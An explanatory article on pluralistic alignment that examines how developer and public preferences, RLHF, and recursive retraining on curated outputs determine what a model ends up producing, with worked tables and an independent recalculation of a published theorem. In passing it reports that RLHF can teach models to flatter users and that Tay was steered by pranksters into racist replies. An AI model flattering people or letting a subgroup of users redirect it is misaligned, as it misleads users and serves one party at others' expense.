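# Pluralistic alignment: how the overlap between developers' and the public's preferences shapes what an AI system serves

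## What does it mean for a system to serve both its developer and the public?

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to respect differing human values and preferences instead of a single average of them. It is a branch of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. At least two parties shape any commercial system. The developer chooses what to train the model on. The public, meaning the people who use the system or feel its effects, rewards some outputs by rating them highly, sharing them or coming back for more. Whether one system can serve both depends largely on whether some output ranks highest for both.

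Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, and its staff wanted longer chats. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, labelled each chatbot message in many logged conversations by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a message counted as engaging if the user replied at all. They trained a second model on those labels to predict how engaging a message would be. The chatbot drafted several replies at each turn, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversation length rose by up to 70 per cent and retention by more than 30 per cent.

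So the developer got what it wanted, but it is harder to tell whether the users did. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find the replies captivating will talk for longer, which is a fair guess for an app people use for amusement. For someone who wants to know what a blood-test result means, a long session is a drawback. Even among companion chatbots, length is poor evidence of benefit. In the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. This is a correlation from an unusual group of users, but it is still a reason not to treat time spent chatting as a measure of welfare.

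Other developers say they don't aim for longer sessions. According to OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to what is useful. Return visits are probably a better measure of usefulness than time spent, though people also return to things that don't benefit them.

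### Preferred sets and the three cases

To compare two parties' wishes exactly, theorists write each party's wishes as a reward function, which gives every possible output a number for how much that party values it. The outputs with the highest number form the party's preferred set. If $r_D$ is the developer's reward function and $r_P$ the public's, the preferred sets are

$$A_D = \arg\max_x r_D(x), \qquad A_P = \arg\max_x r_P(x).$$

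*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) calls the developer the "owner" and distinguishes three cases by comparing these sets. In an invented example that covers all three, a user asks a chatbot what a blood-test result means, and the chatbot could give any of four replies. Only the developer's business changes between cases; the public's rewards stay the same. Bold marks each party's highest numbers.

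Suppose the developer lives on subscriptions and keeps its customers by solving their problems:

| Reply | Developer | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer | **5** | **3** |
| Correct answer plus a question to put to the doctor | **5** | **3** |
| Correct answer, reached slowly | 1 | 1 |
| Warm reply that never answers | 2 | 0 |

The two preferred sets are identical, which Falahati and colleagues call perfect alignment. The term overstates the agreement, since the parties score the replies differently and disagree about which of the bottom two is worse. Neither difference affects the classification.

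Now suppose the developer mostly cares about follow-up messages:

| Reply | Developer | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer | 2 | **3** |
| Correct answer plus a question to put to the doctor | **4** | **3** |
| Correct answer, reached slowly | **4** | 1 |
| Warm reply that never answers | 1 | 0 |

The developer's and the public's sets of most preferred answers overlap but are not identical, which is called partial alignment. The answer that includes a question for the doctor is in both sets, so it is a shared optimum.

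Finally, suppose the developer sells advertising by the minute:

| Reply | Developer | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer | 0 | **3** |
| Correct answer plus a question to put to the doctor | 1 | **3** |
| Correct answer, reached slowly | **4** | 1 |
| Warm reply that never answers | 3 | 0 |

Here the sets have nothing in common. The parties have conflicting optima, or in the paper's terms disjoint alignment.

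The developer's and the public's favourite outputs can partly overlap only if there are ties, meaning that a party likes several outputs equally well. If each had exactly one favourite, the two would either coincide or differ. Falahati and colleagues specify these ties by hand. In one of their experiments, the parties care only about the length of a text. A developer who likes two to four words and a public that likes four to six can both be fully content with four. Falahati and colleagues prove that, in their model, the outputs that survive many rounds of retraining depend on whether the two sets of favourites are identical, partly overlap or have nothing in common.

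### How a model learns a reward from comparisons

Nobody hands a developer the public's reward function. The usual way to estimate one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly as follows:

1. The developer takes a language model that can already write and has it produce two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better one. The record holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.
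3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give chosen answers higher numbers than rejected ones.
4. The developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The third step needs a link between numbers and choices. The standard link, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one output over another depends only on the difference in their rewards:

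$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

In the tables, the public's reward is 3 for the short correct answer and 1 for the slow one, so the short answer wins with probability $e^3/(e^3+e^1) = 20.1/22.8$, or about 0.88. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time.

Training runs this calculation backwards. The developer sees only the annotators' choices and adjusts the reward model to make those choices as likely as possible. If annotators prefer the short answer 88 times in 100, the best-fitting reward difference is about 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences count, rewards of 103 and 101 would fit the same choices as well as 3 and 1, so a developer's 3 and a public's 3 aren't necessarily comparable. One good reason to define the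 three cases by preferred sets is that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which outputs rank highest.

Falahati and colleagues also use the formula for curation, which means selecting which of a model's outputs to keep and train on. A party picks from a pool of outputs, choosing each with probability proportional to $e^r$. From the four replies above, the public would pick each of its two favourites about 46 per cent of the time, the slow answer 6 per cent and the non-answer 2 per cent.

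The formula assumes that the choices reveal what people value, but there are reasons to doubt this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators judge under instructions and time pressure, that reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Annotators are also not the public. They follow the developer's instructions on prompts the developer selects, and their preferences may determine how a model treats people quite unlike them.

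Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, sorts the signals a developer might train on by the trouble they cause:

- Feedback that tracks benefit to the user creates no conflict.
- Satisfaction scores are an imperfect stand-in for the user's interests. Relying on them is at first a matter of competence, and becomes a matter of loyalty if the developer knows about a failure and leaves it alone because fixing it would cost engagement.
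- Engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue bring in an interest of the developer's own.

Lange's idea of a conflict of interest is close to the three cases but not the same. For Lange, a developer has a conflict of interest as soon as its own stake can sway its judgement, even if no user is harmed, just as a trustee who invests a client's money in her own venture does wrong even if the venture makes money. A developer could therefore have a conflict of interest even when the two preferred sets coincide. Lange also notes that a model can learn to flatter users even if its developer doesn't profit from it. Human raters tend to reward agreement, so RLHF can teach the model to flatter.

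### Direct and social alignment

So far "the public" has mostly meant users, but Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, consider everyone a system affects. They call a system directly aligned when its goals are consistent with those of its operator (their word for whoever creates, runs and controls it), regardless of the effect on anyone else. A system is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of all those affected.

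One of their examples shows how a system can serve its operator but not the public. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the same software is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is social.

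In their account, direct and social alignment differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and whom nobody compensates. A hiring system that discriminates unfairly imposes an externality on applicants, and a surveillance system imposes one on the people it watches. Externalities can also be good, as when a research tool benefits society far more than it benefits its maker. Social alignment requires the balance of benefits and harms that society would choose, which may include some harmful side effects.

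Serving the public requires a way to state what society would choose. Economists use a social welfare function, which combines everyone's well-being into one score, and the choice of function can change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy gives three people 9, 9 and 0 units of well-being, and another gives each of them 5. A utilitarian function adds the numbers, so the unequal policy scores higher, 18 to 15. A Rawlsian function counts only the worst-off person's well-being, so the equal policy scores higher, 5 to 0.

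Korinek and Balwit do not expect a complete social ranking to exist in practice. People may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about which of B and C is better. A system counts as socially aligned if it respects the rankings people generally agree on, and they look to governance to settle some of the others. This standard is workable for discrimination or saving lives, but it doesn't cover contested questions, so a system could take one side of every unresolved dispute and still meet it.

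### Pluralistic alignment and fair process

Pluralistic alignment has most to add on contested questions. In *Position*, a roadmap for the field, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a system pluralistic if it can represent diverse human values and perspectives. It can do this by laying out the reasonable answers, adopting a given outlook on request, or matching the spread of opinion in a population. They object that RLHF implicitly fits the "average" preference and so treats variation between people as noise. If half of a chatbot's users want blunt criticism of their writing and half want encouragement, a reply midway between the two may be no one's first choice.

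But someone must still decide which answers count as reasonable and which outlooks a model may adopt. The philosopher Iason Gabriel treats this as a question of fair process. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and colleagues describe alignment as a relation between four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one at another's expense, for instance the developer over the user, or the user over society. This definition needs a standard for what counts as disproportionate, and people can question who chose that standard.

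Gabriel argues that an AI system should follow principles that come out of fair public deliberation and that people actively endorse. Participants must be able to accept how the principles were chosen, but they need not share a moral outlook. Gabriel objects to finding the correct moral theory and building it in, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value and will continue to do so. Even a developer who had found the right theory could not expect to convince everyone of it, and building it in anyway would impose one group's values on the rest.

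This mostly shifts the difficulty to designing the deliberation and deciding who takes part. Still, it is easier to judge whether a procedure gave people a fair hearing than whether it reached the moral truth. The approach also exposes a weakness in current practice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* observes that the principles guiding training often rest on developers' private decisions.

### What the three cases leave out

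Sorting preferences into three cases treats the public as one agent with one reward function. Falahati and colleagues acknowledge this and say the next step is to model a game with many different agents. Who counts as "the public" is also debatable. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) groups end users with developers, as people directly involved in a system, and separates both from people the system merely affects. LaCroix adds that the set of preferences a group shares shrinks rapidly as the group grows.

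Adding up people's rewards can hide disagreement among them, even in a group of three. Suppose Ann likes outputs A and B, Ben likes B and C, and Cem likes A and C. Any two of them have an output they both like, but no output satisfies all three people. If each person's reward is 1 for an output they like and 0 for one they don't, every output has a total reward of 2, so the public appears equally happy with all three outputs. A developer who prefers A would then seem to share an optimum with the public, even though Ben doesn't like A.

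A preferred set also leaves out everything below the top. Suppose the developer rates three replies 10, 9 and 0, and the public rates the same replies 0, 9 and 10. The preferred sets have nothing in common, yet the middle reply would nearly satisfy both sides. If both 9s were 1s, the sets would be the same, but the compromise would be almost worthless. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* quotes Askell and colleagues' broader definition of alignment as "the degree of overlap between the way two agents rank different outcomes". This definition would count the shared second choice, but it would not distinguish the 9s from the 1s, because the rankings are the same in both versions. That difference may be what matters most to the people who have to live with the compromise.

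## What happens when developers and the public share a preferred outcome?

One round of selection leaves many second choices in place. In the blood-test example, a public choosing among the four replies would still pick the slow answer 6 per cent of the time. But if the developer trains the next model on the chosen outputs, lets people choose again from its outputs, and keeps repeating the process, a mild preference compounds because each round starts from the results of the last.

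Something like this already happens with image generators. Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user picks a favourite to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it is trained on outputs that users picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) takes this as its guiding example and works out what happens when models are repeatedly retrained on such data and one party does all the selecting.

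### One party selects

In their model, the current system produces a pool of $K$ outputs. The selecting party picks one, again with probabilities proportional to $e^r$, and the developer trains the next model on many such picks. Ferbach and colleagues first assume perfect training, meaning that the new model produces each output exactly as often as it occurs among the picks.

How often does a particular output $x$ occur among them? Any of the $K$ places in the pool may hold $x$, each with probability $p_t(x)$, and $x$ must then win against the other $K-1$ outputs. Adding up the $K$ places gives

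$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H(x), \qquad H(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,w(x)}{w(x) + w(y_1) + \dots + w(y_{K-1})}\right],$$

where $w$ is short for $e^r$, the $y_j$ are the competitors and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the competitors the model might produce. $H(x)$ is the selection weight. An output with a weight above 1 becomes more common, and one with a weight below 1 becomes rarer. The weight never exceeds $K$, so with pools of four no picture can become more than four times as common in a single round.

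Large pools make the weight much simpler. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $K$ gives

$$H(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{\dfrac{w(x)}{K} + \dfrac{w(y_1) + \dots + w(y_{K-1})}{K}}\right].$$

As $K$ grows, the first term in the denominator shrinks to zero. By the law of large numbers, the second settles at the average of $e^r$ over everything the model currently produces. Writing $\bar{w}_t$ for that average gives

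$$H(x) \;\to\; \frac{w(x)}{\bar{w}_t}.$$

An output's share grows when its $e^r$ is above the current average. That average rises as better outputs spread, so a decent output's share can grow in early rounds and shrink in later ones.

After $t$ rounds with large pools, the probability of an output $x$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$, where $p_0$ is the first model's distribution and $r(x)$ is the output's reward. If one output's reward is 1 higher than another's, the odds between them grow in its favor by a factor of about 2.7 every round. The ratio between two outputs with equal rewards never changes. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop ends with only the highest-reward outputs, in the proportions in which the first model produced them. This holds for any pool of two or more, though the pool size affects the speed. The proof requires that the first model produces some of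 the highest-reward outputs, because selection can't create new ones.

The formula also connects the loop to RLHF. Developers who use RLHF usually penalise differences between the model and its starting point. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal output distribution is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, which is what $t$ rounds of large-pool selection produce when $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds therefore correspond to RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$, compared with $\beta = 1$ for one round. Users who enlarge their favourite pictures can push later models a long way towards their tastes, even though nobody has estimated a reward function.

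Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favouring those that a separate classifier rated most likely to show an aeroplane. Aeroplanes came to dominate, as the theory predicts. Selecting only for clear pictures can also reduce their variety. In a second run, they favoured images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever the label. The proportions of the ten classes drifted further and further apart, because the classifier's confidence varies with the class.

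Disagreement among the people selecting doesn't necessarily prevent this. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, let tastes vary at random from rater to rater, and the outputs with the highest average appeal still take over. The model learning only from its own outputs matters more. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train partly on each other's outputs. Selecting more of one model's training data by its users' preferences can then make that model serve those users worse, because the change affects the other model, whose outputs the first model trains on.

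### Both parties select

In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati and colleagues keep the single model and add a second selector. Each round has four steps:

1. The developer draws a pool from the current data and picks outputs according to its own reward function.
2. The developer trains a new model on the picks.
3. The public sees what the new model produces and keeps some of it, for instance by upvoting or sharing, according to the public's reward function.
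4. The outputs that the public kept join the dataset, and the next round begins.

In this sequential selection, both parties filter the outputs in every round, one after the other. The theorems assume that both reward functions stay fixed and that the original data eventually become a negligible part of the dataset.

Suppose first that developers and the public prefer the same set of outputs. Falahati and colleagues prove that the model's probability then concentrates on that set. For any margin around the set, however small, the probability of an output outside the margin after $t$ rounds is at most $Ce^{-ct}$ for some positive constants $C$ and $c$, so it shrinks at least exponentially fast. If the set contains a single output, the model converges to producing only that output.

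If the sets merely overlap, the same thing happens on the overlap. An output that only one party ranks highest disappears along with the outputs that neither does. For a finite list of outputs, one formula covers both cases:

$$p_\infty(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(A_D \cap A_P)} \quad \text{for } x \in A_D \cap A_P, \qquad p_\infty(x) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

When pools are large, the developer's selection multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r_D(x)}$ and the public's multiplies it by $e^{r_P(x)}$, apart from rescaling. A full round therefore multiplies it by $e^{r_D(x)+r_P(x)}$, as a single selector with reward $r_D + r_P$ would. A shared optimum maximizes both rewards, so it also maximizes their sum, and only another shared optimum can equal it. The order in which the parties select makes no difference here.

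In the blood-test tables, with the subscription developer, the short correct answer and the answer with a question for the doctor both have a combined reward of 8, the highest available. Both remain, in whatever ratio the first model wrote them. With the developer who wants follow-up messages, the answer with the question has a combined reward of 7 and the short answer has 5. The short answer disappears, even though the public likes both answers equally.

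Survival in the first case depends on an exact tie. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a single selector without reference data, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can replace the surviving outputs with an entirely different set if some outputs have rewards close enough to the top. If the subscription developer came to prefer the longer answer by 0.01, the short one would eventually disappear, but after a hundred rounds the odds would have moved only from even to 2.7 to 1 in the longer answer's favor. Near-ties therefore behave much like ties over the number of rounds that a real developer is likely to run.

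### Four outputs, round by round

To see how fast this happens, suppose four outputs start equally likely. Both parties like the first, only the developer likes the second, only the public likes the third, and neither likes the fourth. Each party's reward is 1 for an output it likes and 0 otherwise, and the pools are large.

The developer selects first. The average of $e^r$ is $(e+1)/2 = 1.86$, so each output the developer likes has a weight of $2.72/1.86 = 1.46$ and rises from 25 to 37 per cent. The other two each have a weight of $1/1.86 = 0.54$ and fall to 13 per cent. The public then selects from the new model's outputs with the same two weights, raising the shared output from 37 to 53 per cent.

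After $t$ rounds the four probabilities stand in the ratio $e^{2t} : e^t : e^t : 1$. These terms add up to $(1+e^t)^2$, so the shared output has probability

$$\left(\frac{e^t}{1+e^t}\right)^2.$$

| Rounds | Both like it | Only the developer | Only the public | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 53% | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| 3 | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.7% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

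If the shared output is rare at first, the result is the same but takes more rounds. A shared output that starts at 1 per cent, with the other three at 33 per cent each, reaches 23 per cent after three rounds and 69 per cent after five. Small pools also slow the process. With pools of two, the shared output in the original example would reach 38 per cent after one round instead of 53.

The way the dataset grows could matter far more. The theorems assume that the developer's pool matches the current model's output, and the example assumes that each pool comes entirely from the public's latest picks. But in the loop as described, old material stays in the dataset. If the developer draws evenly from everything collected so far, each new batch only dilutes the old material. The shared output still comes to dominate, but the others no longer decline exponentially. In this example, once the shared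 output dominates, the share of outputs that only one party likes falls by about a third each time the dataset doubles. A developer with a large archive could run many rounds before anyone noticed a difference.

### Two experiments

Falahati and colleagues first tested their theorems on points in a plane. The developer and the public each have a circle of radius 1 and give every point inside it a reward of 1. Points outside the circle get a negative reward that falls with distance from the edge. The experiment starts with 1,000 points scattered evenly over a 10-by-10 square. In each of 100 rounds, the developer selects 100 points, a simple statistical model learns their distribution and generates 200 new ones, and the public selects 50 of those to add to the dataset.

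When the two circles coincided, the points gathered inside and nearly all of them satisfied both parties. When Falahati and colleagues made the circles overlap only partly, with centres 1.5 apart, the points gathered in the lens where the circles cross, and the regions that only one party liked emptied out. The lens covers about 14 per cent of each circle, and only four or five of the original 1,000 points would be expected to fall in it. The points gathered there even though the original points, if none were thrown away, still made up a sixth of the dataset at the end.

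The second experiment, on text length, used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It started with 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles. Each round, the developer selected 1,000 sentences and trained the model on them, the model wrote 2,000 new ones, and the public selected 1,000. When both wanted sentences of exactly four words, the average length settled at four within ten rounds.

The overlapping case is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. The main text gives the ranges mentioned earlier (two to four words and four to six), which share only four. The caption of the results figure gives one to three and three to five, which share only three. The reported average settled at around three to four words, which is near the overlap on either description. But an average can't show that only sentences of the shared length remained, because a mixture of three-word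 and four-word sentences would also average in that range, and on either description one of those lengths is in only one party's range. The circles are better evidence for the theorem because one can see where the points went.

### When is the lost variety a loss?

Each party ends up with the outputs that its reward function ranks highest. Falahati and colleagues nevertheless call the case of identical sets a "consensus trap" and the result of partial overlap a "lowest common denominator", and they suggest that a healthy system may need some disagreement. The loss they describe must therefore lie in something the two reward functions leave out. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loop can keep competing favourites when one party, drawn at random, makes each selection, instead of both selecting in sequence.

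A reward function scores one output at a time, so the most obvious thing it leaves out is variety. Someone who rates a lasagne recipe above every other recipe doesn't want lasagne every night. But people asking about a blood-test result want the right answer every time, and the purpose of selection is to remove replies that never answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that less variety does no harm when a task has one correct value but matters for recommendations, surveys and brainstorming.

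Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much of the lost variety was worth having. They studied Olmo 3, a family of openly published language models, before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Like a retraining loop, this ordinary training narrows what a model produces. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, first across all of them and then across only the correct ones. A drop in variety that disappears among the correct answers came from removing mistakes, while a drop that remains is a narrowing among good answers.

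| Task | Share of the lost variety that was narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following exact formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| Basic programming problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Writing short functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On the last task, almost all the lost answers were wrong, and neither developers nor users would want them back. With stories, the effective number of distinct stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, even though an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97 per cent of the time. A reward that scores stories one at a time can't measure this loss of variety. The largest losses came on questions about contested values, where the version of Olmo 3 trained to reason before answering lost 78 per cent of its variety in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues' measures can't show which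 viewpoints disappeared, which is the most important thing to know for pluralistic alignment.

Evidence that different models have converged on the same answers is weaker than it first looked. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended questions and found that the 50 most similar answers to a question came, on average, from about eight different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original comparison was with answers to unrelated questions, and any two answers to the same question will look alike by that standard. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the effect is real. They also found that prompting reliably raises the measured variety, so users who ask for variety may still get some of it. Karouzos and colleagues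 had concluded that changes at the time of answering aren't enough to restore variety, but they tested only switching off the model's written reasoning.

Developers and the public can also agree for poor reasons. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on output variety, cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators tended to favour answers that were already likely under an untuned model, even when the alternatives were equally correct. If developers' staff and users share this preference, their preferred sets will overlap partly because of it, and a retraining loop will discard unusual answers that are just as good. Worse, both parties may like a convincing but false answer, which the loop would treat like any other shared optimum. On questions designed to invite common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the majority of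 16 answers made the models less accurate than taking one, because the models had converged on the misconception.

The theorems also assume that people's tastes don't change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets the public's taste move a little in each round towards the average of what the model shows. When the model then trains only on what users select, it can end up producing a single output, which users come to prefer. This can happen with any output that has distinct features, provided that the model already produces it most of the time and users' tastes start close enough to it. People surveyed at that point would be fully satisfied, including those who would have chosen something else before the first round.

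## Who prevails when developers and the public share no preferred outcome?

A developer who sells advertising by the minute wants the answer about the blood test to come slowly, while the public wants it short. No reply ranks highest for both. Falahati and colleagues have a theorem for this case too, again with the developer filtering first and the public second in every round. The developer's preferred set fixes what can survive, and the public chooses within it. The model ends up producing only outputs in

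$$A_{P|D} = \arg\max_{x \in A_D} r_P(x),$$

which are the public's favourites among the developer's favourites. Everything outside the developer's set becomes exponentially rarer, and so does anything inside it that the public likes less.

The advertising developer likes the slow answer best, so the slow answer takes over. The public's preference matters only if the developer is indifferent. If the warm reply that never answers earned the developer just as much, the public's mild preference for the slow answer would decide between the two. Falahati and colleagues call this a "best of the worst" outcome and compare it to choosing from what a platform's algorithms have already let through. They attribute the developer's power to moving first.

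### Does selecting first give the developer an advantage?

The published paper leaves its proofs to an extended version. The independent calculation below gives a different answer from the paper's.

With large pools the two parties' rewards add up, as they did for overlapping sets, so after $t$ rounds

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,(r_D(x)+r_P(x))}.$$

The outputs with the highest combined reward remain, regardless of who selects first. This calculation agrees with the theorem for overlapping sets, but the two can give different results when there is no shared optimum.

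They give the same result for the advertising developer. The combined rewards of the four replies are 3, 4, 5 and 3, and the slow answer has the 5. But suppose the developer finds a way to show an advertisement next to the suggested question for the doctor, and its reward for that reply rises from 1 to 2.5. That reply's combined reward rises to 5.5 and becomes the highest. Under the published theorem the result would not change, because the slow answer would still be the developer's only favourite.

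Three outputs are enough to show the general form of the disagreement. The developer prefers A, the public prefers B, and both rate a compromise, M, at $m$, a value between 0 and 1.

| Output | Developer | Public | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M | $m$ | $m$ | $2m$ |

According to the theorem, A survives for every $m$ below 1, even if both parties rate the compromise at 0.99. According to the combined rewards, M instead survives whenever $m$ is above 0.5. That threshold makes sense because a coin toss between A and B would give each party 0.5 on average, so both do better with M. Below 0.5, A and B tie for the highest combined reward and both remain, in the same proportions as in the first model's output, so neither party prevails.

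If all three start equally common, the shares develop as follows:

| Rounds | M, if $m = 0.8$ | A and B, each | M, if $m = 0.2$ | A and B, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 48% | 26% | 22% | 39% |
| 3 | 75% | 12% | 8% | 46% |
| 5 | 91% | 5% | 2% | 49% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 49.9% |

Old material in the dataset would slow all of this down but wouldn't change which output grows fastest.

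When pools are small, the party that selects first has an advantage. Suppose A and B are the only outputs and start out equally common, the developer prefers A and the public prefers B, and each chooses from pairs. The developer's selection raises A's share from 50 to 61.6 per cent. The public then has to pick A from the 38 per cent of its pairs that contain only A, so its selection lowers A's share only to 50.6 per cent. This surplus compounds, and A reaches 60 per cent after ten rounds and 91 per cent after 25. If the public selected first, B would gain by the same amount.

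This gives A a first-mover advantage, but it mainly settles ties and doesn't protect A against a good compromise. If A has nearly taken over and both parties still choose from pairs, a rare compromise M that both rate at 0.8 loses 10 per cent of its share in the developer's selection and gains 38 per cent in the public's. M therefore grows by about 24 per cent a round, so the published outcome isn't stable even in this case.

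In a master's thesis on the same loop, *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, Falahati (2026) argues that the order in which the parties apply their preferences is critical. If the calculation above is right, order matters much only when pools are small and the contest is close.

### Strict filters and control of training

The developer can still prevail for other reasons. Suppose its filter is stricter than the public's, so that its rewards count $\lambda$ times in every selection. The surviving outputs then maximise $\lambda r_D + r_P$. In the three-output example, A scores $\lambda$ and M scores $m(\lambda + 1)$, so A beats M when

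$$\lambda > \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

For a compromise that both rate at 0.8, the developer's filter has to be more than 4 times as strict as the public's. That threshold rises to 9 times at 0.9 and 99 times at 0.99. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, outcomes are ranked by the developer's reward, and the public's reward only breaks ties. This is exactly the published theorem's result, so the theorem would be correct for a developer infinitely stricter than the public.

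A party's strictness is how consistently it chooses, which the Bradley–Terry model represents by the size of its reward differences. Strictness is unrelated to how much the party cares. A developer with a reward difference of 1 between A and B picks A from a pair 73 per cent of the time. If the difference is five times as large, it picks A more than 99 per cent of the time. A developer could get the same effect by running its filter five times before anyone outside the company sees the results.

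Pool size also affects who prevails. Wei and colleagues prove that larger pools make selection stricter in a closely related loop with a single selecting party. This probably favours developers, because a developer can score thousands of drafts automatically while a Midjourney user compares four pictures. In a model that produces almost nothing but A, a compromise that both parties rate at 0.6 gains about 22 per cent a round if both choose from large pools, but loses 13 per cent a round if the developer has large pools and the public has only pairs.

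Control of training is a more direct source of power. If the public's choices never reach the training step, only the developer's reward compounds:

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r_D(x)}.$$

Taken literally, the equations in Falahati and colleagues' paper describe this situation. One assumption sets the next model's distribution equal to the developer's selection from the current model's distribution, without using the public's reward. But then everything in the developer's preferred set would survive, so the public couldn't choose even within that set, and the theorem for overlapping sets wouldn't hold. The developer who wanted follow-up messages would keep both the slow answer and the answer with a question, although the public likes the slow one much less.

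So the theorem for overlapping sets needs the public's choices to feed back into training. Once they do, the theorem for conflicting optima needs something extra, such as a very strict developer. The outcomes for the three-output example, with large pools, are:

| Arrangement | Survives if $m = 0.2$ | Survives if $m = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties' choices reach training, equally strict | A and B | M |
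| Both reach training, developer 3 times as strict | A | M |
| Both reach training, developer 5 times as strict | A | A |
| Only the developer's choices reach training | A | A |
| Published theorem | A | A |

The public can also overpower the developer if the developer hardly filters. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an example, although it wasn't retrained in rounds like the models above. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 and designed it to learn conversation from the tweets it received. Within 24 hours, a group of pranksters had trained it to mix racist remarks into its replies. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) describes this partly as a conflict between creators and users: Microsoft mainly wanted Tay to imitate a normal person, and the users mainly wanted entertainment. The pranksters were only some of the users, but they got their way by sending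 many extreme messages.

### What the experiments can tell

Falahati and colleagues ran both their experiments with conflicting optima. In the first, they moved the centres of the two circles 3 units apart, leaving a 1-unit gap between their edges. The points gathered inside the developer's circle, on the side facing the public's, as the theorem predicts.

When both parties are equally strict, the combined rewards predict a tie between the facing edges of the two circles, but the points gathered at only one edge. At the point of the developer's circle nearest to the public's, the developer's reward is 1 and the public's is −2, for a total of −1. The matching point on the public's circle also totals −1. On the straight line between the circles, the total is −2 everywhere.

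But the parties weren't equally strict, and in an exact tie any difference in strictness decides the result. If neither party could pick the same point twice, the developer's selection of 100 points from 1,000 could make a kind of point at most ten times as common in the first round, while the public's selection of 50 from 200 could make it at most four times as common. The developer's advantage then widened as the dataset grew.

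The simulation is good evidence that the developer prevails under those settings, but it can't show whether the reason is moving first or the quotas. Letting the public select first, or swapping the quotas, would separate the two explanations. The simulation also couldn't have produced a winning compromise, because no point between the circles had a combined reward as high as the edges did.

In the GPT-2 experiment, the difference in quotas was larger. The developer kept at most a tenth of the sentences and the public kept half, so the public's selection could no more than double the share of any kind of sentence. The average sentence length moved towards three to four words, then rose slowly and settled at about four.

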